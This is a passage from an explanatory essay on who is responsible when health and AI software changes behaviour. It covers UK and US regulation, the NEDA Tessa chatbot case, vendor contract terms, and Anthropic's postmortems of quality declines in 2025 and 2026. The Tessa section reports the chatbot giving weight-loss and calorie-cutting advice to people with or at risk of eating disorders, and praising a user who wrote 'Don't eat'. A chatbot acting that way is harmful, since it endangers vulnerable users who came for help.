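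Everyone in the third column works for the screening service. The service can assign duties to its own staff, but it needs a contract to impose them on the two companies. If the equipment maker doesn't announce an upgrade, the equipment manager is accountable for a task the maker failed to do. The comparison of recall rates is the most important line in the table because the service can do it without help and would notice a jump even if it had not heard about the upgrade.

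### The English safety standards

England requires manufacturers and customers to document some of this work. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that deploy and use them, such as hospitals. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Manufacturers and deploying organizations must each have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk, who oversees the process and approves the main documents.

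The manufacturer begins with a hazard log, a list of ways its product could contribute to harm. For each hazard, it records the possible causes, the estimated likelihood and severity, and the controls that should reduce the risk. The manufacturer then uses this evidence to argue, in a clinical safety case report, that the product is safe enough to release. The hospital uses these documents as a starting point for its own hazard log and safety case, which cover the local configuration, staff and connected systems. Some of the manufacturer's controls become tasks for the hospital, such as training users or testing a connection before the product goes live.

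Suppose an English hospital bought a record system with an alert like the one for amiodarone. The manufacturer's log might include the hazard that an alert stops because a drug's code has changed. One control could be a software report of rules with outdated codes, which the manufacturer would have to build. Another could be a warning from the pharmacy to the alert team before any code changes, which only the hospital could arrange. If the alert later stopped, an investigator could look up who had accepted each control and check whether they had carried it out, which would be harder under a general duty to share responsibility.

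Both standards still apply after installation, so the manufacturer and the hospital must monitor safety and reassess the risks when they modify the system. But they can only reassess modifications they know about, and a hazard log contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. In a case like Aberdeen's (the English standards do not apply in Scotland), the AI vendor's log would have helped only if it mentioned new software on the X-ray machines. The machine maker would have had little reason to list the effect of its upgrade on another company's AI. Only the screening service would have dealt with both companies, so it would have had the best chance of seeing the connection, despite having the least technical knowledge of either product.

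NHS Digital issued the current versions of both standards in 2018. NHS England, which absorbed NHS Digital in 2023, has since begun to review them. A useful amendment for unexplained changes would require a reassessment whenever a system's results shift beyond an agreed limit, even if nobody has reported a modification.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. A manufacturer normally must make a new submission before changing an authorized device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for AI, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review a set of planned changes in advance, usually along with the device itself.

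The plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and it specifies the results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks. Ardic and Dinc add that a plan should connect updates to monitoring, so that the manufacturer has criteria for acting when performance in ordinary use differs from what it expected.

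Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol and the new version passes the tests. It might retrain a model on more images or extend it to a new type of scanner. The device must keep its intended use, so the plan cannot turn a tool for detecting breast cancer into one for predicting heart disease. Changes can also differ between sites, so the maker of a breast-screening AI could include in the plan a method for setting a new threshold whenever a clinic's X-ray software changes. It could then fix a problem like Aberdeen's without a new review.

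However, the plan does not ensure that the manufacturer finds out about the upgrade. It applies to one company's device and does not require the scanner's maker to announce new software or the clinic to report installing it. It also does not cover the clinic's own settings, such as a rule about which patients' images go to the AI. An unchanged model can also lose accuracy as patients and clinical practice change. Ardic and Dinc describe a choice between locked models, whose test results are easier to interpret, and controlled updates, which may be necessary to maintain accuracy. A hospital with a locked model can at least rule out a model update when the results shift.

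An authorized update can look like an unexplained change to the customer. The new version of Transpara, for example, gave the lowest score to fewer mammograms, and a vendor could release a comparable update under a change control plan without a new review. The FDA expects manufacturers to tell users about such updates, but a notice to the IT department may never reach the radiologists who see the scores.

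### The end of a US transparency rule

Many predictive tools in hospital records are not subject to FDA device review. The main federal source of information about these tools was ONC's certification program. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that certified record software offering a predictive tool has had to provide 31 "source attributes" since January 2025. These include who developed and paid for the tool, the patients it is meant for, the data it was trained on, how well it performs, and how its developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

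ONC is removing both requirements, effective December 28, 2026. It finalized the change in October 2026 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which cuts certification rules more widely to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules.

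A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. That objection is a good one, particularly for disputes about changes in behavior, because the attributes gave a hospital a written description of what the vendor had promised to compare with the tool's later results. They would not have revealed a change by themselves, and a description of a model's training data does not show what happened to a laboratory feed last week. But without an agreed starting point, the vendor can more easily argue that the tool always behaved as it does now.

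Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every update. Large hospital groups may be able to insist on this, but small ones probably have less bargaining power. The essay also notes that no federal rule will require developers to keep monitoring these tools' performance. Some vendors may do so anyway, but a hospital that wants to be sure will have to do the monitoring itself or pay someone else to.

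It also advises hospitals to record how often their staff overrule a tool. A Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to authorize treatments shows how such figures can be useful. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinician review. These figures provide a baseline, though they don't show a change over time. If the gap between them suddenly widened, the agency would know that the AI, the requests or the reviewers had changed.

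The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, has also put more of this work on hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health care organizations and technology companies. Its seven elements include a governance structure, continuing quality checks, risk and bias assessments, and confidential reporting of safety events. Under this approach, the hospital would be the one to notice an unexplained change and would report it to the vendor if the product seemed to be at fault. But the guidance is voluntary, so it falls short of the Institute of Medicine's proposal to make tests after installation a condition of accreditation.

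Many hospitals already do some of these checks. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated a model for bias. The figures were higher in the 2024 survey, where about four in five hospitals using models reported checking accuracy and a similar share reported some evaluation after installation. The figures are self-reported, and a hospital can count as having evaluated its models after checking one of them once. A single check soon after installation would miss most of the changes that lead to disputes with vendors. Nearly half of the malfunctioning alerts in the 2018 collection from US hospitals had worked correctly at first.

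## The Tessa chatbot and contracts about vendor changes

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, had better evidence for its chatbot, Tessa, than most hospitals have for their risk models, because Tessa had done well in a randomized trial with 700 women. But the vendor later added a feature that the trial had not covered, and in May 2023 users reported that Tessa was giving them weight-loss advice. NEDA and the vendor then disagreed about whether NEDA had agreed to the change.

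### What the trial tested

University researchers built Tessa with money from NEDA, in a project that began in 2018. The chatbot led women at risk of an eating disorder through eight short conversations on subjects such as body image and exercise. It ran on the platform of Cass, a mental health chatbot company then named X2AI. The researchers wrote the answers in advance. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) quotes Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, as saying that by design Tessa "couldn't go off the rails".

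The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), assigned women at high risk of an eating disorder to either Tessa or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more among the women with access to Tessa, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice those of the women on the waiting list. Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

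Prewritten answers could still do harm. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot with 2,409 users. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user replied "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated the user on the hard work. The team found such exchanges by reading transcripts every month, which took at most 60 hours over half a year. They also switched off several functions of the vendor's wider platform that kept interrupting conversations. One user who wrote about "hurting myself" with negative talk got a question about suicide.

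Tessa also contained some AI from the start. A proprietary algorithm classified messages as positive, negative or unsure so that Tessa could give the matching reply. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was therefore never truly rule-based. That is fair, but the algorithm could only choose among prewritten answers, while the feature that Cass added in 2022 wrote new ones and so could make up a diet plan.

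In January 2022, a month before NEDA put Tessa on its website, Chan and colleagues advised chatbot developers to keep track of every change. They also advised developers to keep reading transcripts even after finalizing a chatbot, because any later change could introduce new faults.

### From the upgrade to the withdrawal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | NEDA offers Tessa to visitors at risk of an eating disorder |
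| Later in 2022 | Cass adds a generative question-answering feature to its chatbots, including Tessa |
| October 2022 | NEDA passes on a complaint that Tessa recommends "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones |
| Early 2023 | By Cass's account, NEDA reports an unsuitable generated answer and Cass fixes it |
| March 31, 2023 | NEDA tells its helpline volunteers that it will close the helpline and expand its use of Tessa |
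| May 24, 2023 | NPR reports the closure |
| May 29, 2023 | NEDA learns of weight-loss advice that Tessa gave to Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field |
| May 30, 2023 | NEDA withdraws Tessa |

Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, first asked how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon suggested that she lose one to two pounds a week and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned.

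In its official statement on May 30, NEDA conceded that the current version of Tessa "may have given" harmful information (quoted in Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told VentureBeat that Tessa was a "closed product" and that NEDA had seen nothing like this among 5,289 users. She said that traffic had risen by 600%, that "bad actors" had tried to trick Tessa, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages had been off-message.

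That rate still amounts to about 25 messages, and it doesn't show how often someone who asked about dieting got bad advice. Maxwell's opening question wasn't a trick, either. But the rise in traffic probably helps explain when the new answers were discovered. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), news about the helpline drew people who tested Tessa with many questions about weight loss. Their questions exposed answers that the 2022 feature had made possible.

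The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023) reports that Thompson also cited the trial as proof that Tessa was "helpful and safe". The trial's results applied to the version the researchers had tested, which was no longer running. Thompson later said NEDA had not known this.

### Two accounts of one contract

| Point in dispute | NEDA and the researchers | Cass |
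|---|---|---|
| The 2022 upgrade | Cass did not consult NEDA, and NEDA did not authorize the change | The upgrade was part of the contract |
| The snack advice of October 2022 | The researchers did not write it | It came from the prewritten script, not from generative AI |
| The answer of early 2023 | Thompson does not know which incident Cass means | NEDA reported it and Cass dealt with it right away |

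Both sides could be right about the upgrade, because a contract that lets the vendor improve its service may permit a change that the customer never hears about. Neither The Wall Street Journal nor Michigan Public quotes the clause Cass relied on, so readers cannot judge how clearly it covered generative answers.

The snack advice is harder to attribute because both sides deny that their part of the system produced it. The published accounts date the upgrade only to 2022, so the complaint may have come before or after the upgrade. A dated copy of the script would show whether it contained the advice and when someone added it.

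If Cass is right about early 2023, someone at NEDA had seen a generated answer months before the withdrawal but may not have realized it was generated. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, declined to give details because the incident involved a user's data.

Both organizations apologized, but Cass, which had made the change, maintained that it had kept to the contract. NEDA had to answer to the public for a change it had not controlled. It had also paid nothing for the service, so it probably had little influence over the contract's terms.

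### Hold harmless clauses

Hospitals had been arguing with software vendors about these terms for years. Under a hold harmless clause, one party agrees not to make the other pay for certain losses. It often comes with an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's costs if someone else sues.

In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that such protections left the makers of health software virtually "liability-free", even when hospitals followed the vendor's instructions exactly. According to a summary by Penn Medicine, Koppel's institution, vendors relied on the doctrine of the "learned intermediary", under which clinicians are responsible for software errors because they can supposedly recognize and correct them. In one example, a trauma team happened to notice that a program was miscalculating the pressure inside patients' skulls.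 If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible for any harm.

Koppel and Kreda did not want vendors held responsible for misuse by the customer's staff or for medical circumstances that nobody could have known in advance. Customers were not the only critics of hold harmless clauses. CAP Today's *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (2011) reports that the American Medical Informatics Association called them unethical. The task force behind that position (Goodman, Berner and colleagues, *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors*) included employees of GE Healthcare and Siemens.

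A hold harmless clause settles who pays for an unexplained behavior change without anyone having to find the cause. That saves legal costs, but it also gives the vendor less reason to investigate, and the vendor may be the only party that can inspect the code. The learned intermediary argument is even weaker for a chatbot like Tessa, because there was no clinician between it and the public, and only the user who had come for help could catch a bad answer.

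### The US government's advice to customers

ONC's *EHR Contracts Untangled* (2016), a guide to buying electronic health record systems, recommends assigning each risk to the party with the most control over its causes. Vendors' standard contracts often do the opposite, and many require the hospital to cover patients' claims even if the software caused the harm.

Vendors defend this by arguing that it is too difficult to work out how each factor contributed to a patient's bad outcome. In other words, they treat the difficulty of attribution as a reason to make the customer responsible. ONC suggests replying that the hospital is responsible for practicing medicine and the vendor for what its software does with correctly entered data. If the vendor won't accept a balanced clause, the guide's fallback is to leave liability out of the contract, since most courts would then divide it according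 to who contributed to the loss. The parties would still need evidence of who that was, and several of the guide's other suggestions would help to provide it:

- The contract should name the version and date of the documentation that the product must match. Many vendors promise only that it will match the "then current" documentation, so they could change the product and its description together without breaking the promise.
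- The product should keep passing its acceptance tests for as long as the contract lasts, not only on the day of installation.
- The vendor should report any defect that could affect patients and help investigate serious incidents.
- The customer should be able to consult old versions of the software. If the vendor hosts the product, it should keep those versions and give the customer access when a lawsuit or investigation requires it.
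- One vendor should be the single contact for performance problems, so that it and its suppliers cannot each blame the other.

The guide was written for customers, and its example clauses favor them, but one of its main protections would not have covered the Tessa upgrade. It advises customers to insist that later versions never reduce the features in the original documentation, but Cass had added a feature.

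### What AI vendors promise now

A current AI contract, OpenAI's Services Agreement, has the same gap. Under the May 2025 version, OpenAI may update its services periodically and must notify the customer only if an update "materially reduces" their functionality. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, with 30 days' written notice. A 2026 summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists the same termination right.

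A model that becomes more cautious, or more willing to discuss diets, has not clearly lost any functionality, so OpenAI might not have to announce the update that caused the change. When the right does apply, it lets the customer leave, but not refuse the update or return to the earlier version. Five business days is also a short time to test a replacement.

OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but the customer is solely responsible for judging whether the outputs suit its purpose. With some exceptions, such as gross negligence, neither side's liability can exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A similar cap in Tessa's contract would have limited most claims by NEDA to zero. Customers also have to watch OpenAI's *Service terms*, last updated on November 13, 2026, which override the agreement wherever the two conflict.

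Vendors are more precise about retiring models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. An earlier version of the page, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* from about autumn 2024, promised at least six months. The 60-day period was then an exception for the little-used Claude 1 models. The dates on the current page show how the notice periods changed:

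| Model | Notice | Retirement | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, Claude 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 3 | January 21, 2025 | July 21, 2025 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 189 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | August 13, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 |
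| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 |

A customer that chose Claude Sonnet 3.5 when the notice period promised on the page was six months therefore got two and a half months. The shorter notice matters to a hospital or charity that has to retest a system before switching models, because follow-up in the Tessa trial alone lasted six months.

A vendor that builds a product on a hosted model can hardly guarantee its customers a longer notice period than the host gives. Anthropic's dates do not apply to the versions of its models that Amazon Bedrock and Google run themselves, because those companies set their own schedules. DigitalOcean, which hosts models from several companies, may adjust its notice periods to match theirs.

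Still, a model's retirement is one of the easier changes to attribute. It has a public date, and the old model stops responding, so if a customer's system behaves differently after the switch, the new model is the obvious first thing to check.

### Terms that would have settled the Tessa dispute

NEDA and Cass could have avoided most of their disagreement with five terms. The wording here is invented.

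| Term | A version for Tessa | What it would have settled |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of material change | Any change that lets Tessa give an answer the researchers have not approved | Whether the upgrade was routine |
| Advance notice | Thirty days, in writing, to a named person at NEDA and to the researchers | Whether NEDA knew |
| Right to refuse or roll back | NEDA may keep the prewritten version or return to it within a day | Whether Cass needed NEDA's approval |
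| Access to records | Dated copies of the script, and conversation logs without personal details | Who wrote the snack advice, and what happened in early 2023 |
| Duty to retest | Cass runs an agreed set of questions about food and weight, and the researchers review the answers before release | Who should have caught the dieting advice |

The definition of "material" matters most because the other terms depend on it. If "material" means a loss of functionality, as in OpenAI's agreement, Cass could have added the feature without notice, consent or a new test. A better definition would cover any change that makes the earlier safety evidence inapplicable.

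Retesting is the hardest contract term to write. Nobody can repeat a six-month trial for every update, but experts can read sample answers quickly. In the pilot, a reviewer reviewed 4,000 to 5,000 lines of transcript in two hours or less. At that rate, the 25,000 messages Thompson mentioned would have taken about 10 to 13 hours.

A clean result would not prove a generative chatbot safe, however, because it can always produce an answer that nobody has tested. Thompson said that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. They could do that for a fixed script, but not for a chatbot that writes its own answers. The duty to retest such a chatbot would have to include reading samples of real conversations after each release.

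### The case against a customer veto

Vendors have good reason to resist giving customers a right to refuse changes, because some fixes are urgent. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that when users pointed out flaws in Tessa, Cass could correct them in less than an hour. A strict 30-day notice period would have kept the harmful answers online for a month. OpenAI similarly reserves the right to suspend a service without notice if necessary to stop a security emergency.

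Keeping old versions available also costs money. Anthropic says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and that it has to retire old models to make room for new ones. It has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released. This could help a later investigation, but it does not give customers access, and the weights alone would not reproduce the serving software or the harness.

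A veto over individual updates would be worse for the vendor than a right to keep an old version. If customers could accept or refuse each of ten independent updates, the vendor might have to support 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. If they could only choose where in the sequence to stop, it would have to support at most 11 versions. Cass could also have argued that it shouldn't have to maintain a separate version for a customer that paid nothing.

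These objections count against an unlimited veto, but not against requiring notice or records, which is much less burdensome. A reasonable compromise would let the vendor make emergency fixes at once and explain them afterwards, but require notice of planned changes and let the customer stay on the previous version for a limited time. A customer that refused a safety fix would then be liable for the fault the fix would have removed, unless a statute assigned liability differently. The contract would have to define emergencies narrowly enough to exclude changes such as adding generative answers to a chatbot that already worked, because otherwise a vendor could call almost any update an emergency.

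Small customers may not get even these terms. According to ONC's guide, a customer's bargaining power depends partly on its size, its spending and the vendor's market share. Even with good terms, customers still need to do their own checks. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance on AI software that drafts clinical notes, concludes that vendors' contractual assurances reduce uncertainty about a product, but that clinicians must still guarantee the reliability of each note. NEDA could have asked Tessa a few questions about weight loss every week without Cass's permission, and the complaint in October 2022 gave it a good reason to do so.

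## Two investigations of declining quality at Anthropic

The public has two competing accounts of what happened to Tessa and few records to help decide between them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has twice given a much fuller account of its own mistakes, including dates, technical causes and why it did not find them sooner. The models' weights stayed the same both times. In the summer of 2025 the faults were in the software that serves the models, and in the spring of 2026 they were in Claude Code, the company's coding tool.

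### Three faults in the serving software

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced complaints from August and early September to three separate faults. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sells access directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It aims for the same quality everywhere, but the faults affected some of these routes much more than others.

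| Fault | Began | Models and platforms | Share of requests affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | Sonnet 4 on all platforms | Direct service: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour. Bedrock: at most 0.18%. Vertex AI: under 0.0004% | New routing from September 4, complete on Bedrock by September 18 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2, direct service only | Not published | Anthropic undid the change |
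| Compiler error | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, direct service only | Not published | Anthropic undid the change, for Haiku on September 4 and Opus 3 on September 12, then replaced the method |

The first fault sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. A conversation that started on a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server, so one programmer could get worse answers for a week while a colleague noticed nothing.

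The second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler error was the hardest to find. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks at random from the most likely ones. It calculates these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers for speed. For example, 0.4012 and 0.4008 both round to about 0.4004 in 16 bits. If one step uses the rounded numbers and another uses the more precise ones, the most likely token can differ between them, and the best token may be left out of the random pick.

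Anthropic had noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could behave differently when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

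The faulty shortcut and the removal of the workaround were both causes by Thompson's test. The shortcut was part of the compiler, which a separate team maintains, so even a company that trains and serves its own models depends on a supplier's code. Anthropic did not use this dependence to shift the blame.

### Revising the explanation

Anthropic changed its public explanation several times in less than three weeks. Its first notice, quoted by the software developer Willison in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to an update of the serving software. On September 9, in *Model output quality* (2025), the company reported two more faults, affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, and said both were resolved. Three days later it added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3.

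A customer that used Opus 3 and read the September 9 notice could reasonably have concluded that its own software was to blame. As far as the record shows, Anthropic wasn't hiding anything. It saw the effect on Haiku first and recognized the problem in Opus 3 only when users' reports matched the same pattern. It never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4 and undid the change there as a precaution. A vendor's early notice is therefore weak evidence that nothing else is wrong, even though it is good evidence of the faults it lists.

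### Why the faults resembled random variation

Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones. An example with invented error rates shows why. Suppose ordinary servers answer 5% of questions incorrectly, servers that receive requests by mistake answer 50% incorrectly, and a tester puts 100 questions to Sonnet 4, each in a new conversation.

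| Share of requests misrouted | Expected wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| 0.8% | 5.4 |
| 16% | 12.2 |

The count varies by about two between tests by chance alone, so the tester couldn't distinguish 5.4 from 5. The tester would need roughly 15,000 questions for that gap to reach two standard deviations. At 16%, 100 questions would probably be enough, but the share was that high only in the worst hour.

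Anthropic's own evaluations, the standard test tasks it uses to score its models, did not detect the decline either. This was partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a fault that irritates users may not change the final score. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, because the company had no clear way to compare complaints with its recent changes.

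Privacy rules caused a further delay. To protect customers, they limit when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback. Anthropic knew what it had changed and when, but often couldn't see the bad answers that customers received, and customers had no list of the changes. Detailed reports from users gave engineers the evidence they lacked.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live system, which should catch a routing error that tests elsewhere would miss. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn criticizes the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. Anthropic's published check for the compiler error only prints results for a person to read. Hearn's criticism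 is reasonable because an evaluation measures the whole system, so a fault in one step can easily have little effect on the result. But a unit test would have caught the compiler error only if it had used the particular configurations in which the shortcut failed.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a harness that lets programmers hand whole tasks to Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced about six weeks of complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the endpoint that other software calls directly.

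| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper and faster resumption | The deletion repeated on every turn |
| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell |

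Anthropic didn't have to search for the first change because it had deliberately lowered Claude's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic added several reminders that users could switch back, but most kept the default. Correcting the change took five weeks, mainly because the company had to accept that it had made the wrong tradeoff.

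The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed text, which reduces the computation needed for the next request, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. Engineers therefore decided to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again at every later turn. Claude increasingly lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions also made the cache ineffective, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

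The fault had passed several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. At first, two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard for staff to reproduce. One was internal and involved message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even in the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

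Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had all the relevant code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This supports the company's plan to give reviewers more context, since the fault arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the endpoint and the reasoning feature. But Anthropic already knew that the code contained an error, and it does not report how often the reviewer would flag sound code.

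The staggered dates made the decline look erratic. In March, someone who never left a session idle saw only the lower effort, while a colleague who left sessions idle for long periods saw both problems from March 26. The length limits arrived six days after the caching fix, so a customer might have seen the tool recover and then decline again within a week. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) nevertheless describes the three changes as overlapping.

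### Finding the harmful line in a prompt

Anthropic added the length limits to Claude Code's system prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm.

During the investigation, engineers ran what machine-learning researchers call an ablation: they removed part of a system and measured what happened without it. Here they removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations than before:

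effect of a line = score with the full prompt − score without that line

In one of these evaluations, the length limits accounted for a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limits in its next release.

A difference of this size is easy to miss. If a model completes 70% of coding tasks and engineers run each version of the prompt once on a separate sample, they would need nearly 1,900 tasks per version for a drop of three percentage points to reach two standard deviations. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the results of the other evaluations. If engineers test many lines on many evaluations, a few will appear harmful by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and deleting a line of text is so easy that the company could sensibly act on imperfect evidence.

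Removing one line at a time can also miss combinations. Anthropic blames the limits "in combination with other prompt changes". Two instructions might do harm only together, or each might do the same damage on its own, in which case removing just one would change nothing. The example of the new hospital ward and the shortage of nursing home beds raised the same problem. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical.

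### What customers could have established alone

In 2025 a customer could have recognized the output corruption from a saved answer, because hardly anything in the customer's own configuration would put Thai characters into English text. The misrouting left no such sign, so the best evidence of it would have come from sending the same questions through Vertex AI and Anthropic's own service, since Google's version was almost free of the fault. This test resembles the comparison with the Scottish X-ray machine that missed the upgrade. Testing both services would have shown that the problem was in the serving layer, but not that a routing error caused it.

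The 2026 changes were easier to examine from outside. A programmer could have given the same task to Claude Code and to the unaffected endpoint set to high effort. Worse results from Claude Code would have suggested that the harness was at fault. Claude Code also sent the deletion requests and the system prompt to Anthropic from the customer's own computer, so a skilled customer could in principle have intercepted and read them.

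The fullest customer investigation used saved sessions instead. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before changing it to changing it straight away. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), a copy of the analysis, says that Claude itself wrote the report from the user's data and that it had accidentally deleted most of the January logs, leaving only a summary of the good period for comparison.

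The analysis linked the decline to a February change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. In the discussion *Issue*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that this change affected only how the reasoning was displayed. If so, the customer had detected a real decline and dated much of it correctly, but blamed a harmless change made at about the same time. The customer could hardly have ruled out this mistake, because the reasoning was no longer visible.

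The postmortem also leaves part of the customer's complaint unexplained. The analysis describes a decline that began in February, but the earliest change Anthropic lists dates from March 4. The February decline could have had another cause, or the tasks may have been harder during that period. A user's logs from January might have helped distinguish between these explanations.

Other outside measurements are harder to use. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 3% figure, which comes from a different measure and covers only the length limits. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks. Two older Claude models did so in 50% and 51% of tasks, so this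 result is not evidence of a recent decline.

### The model and the product

Anthropic had once ruled out such problems in principle. When users complained about Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied, in a comment that Willison quotes, that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote. But an unchanged file rules out only changes to the weights. In 2025 the endpoint changed while the weights stayed the same, and in 2026 the product got worse although neither had changed.

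The same ambiguity affects the company's promises. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models." If "models" means the weights and the endpoint, nothing in the postmortem contradicts this. But to make Claude Code faster, Anthropic intentionally chose a setting that had scored slightly lower in its own tests. Customers who pay for Claude Code have no reason to care whether lower quality comes from the model or from a setting.

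Many users suspected that Anthropic had made the changes because it was short of computing power. Nolan reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later that it had made some of the changes for users' benefit. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it attributed the Claude Code problems to the causes in its postmortem. Outsiders cannot test that claim, because lower effort and shorter conversations save computing power whatever the reason for them. Anthropic's changing account made the users' suspicion more believable.

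### Unauthorized changes at xAI

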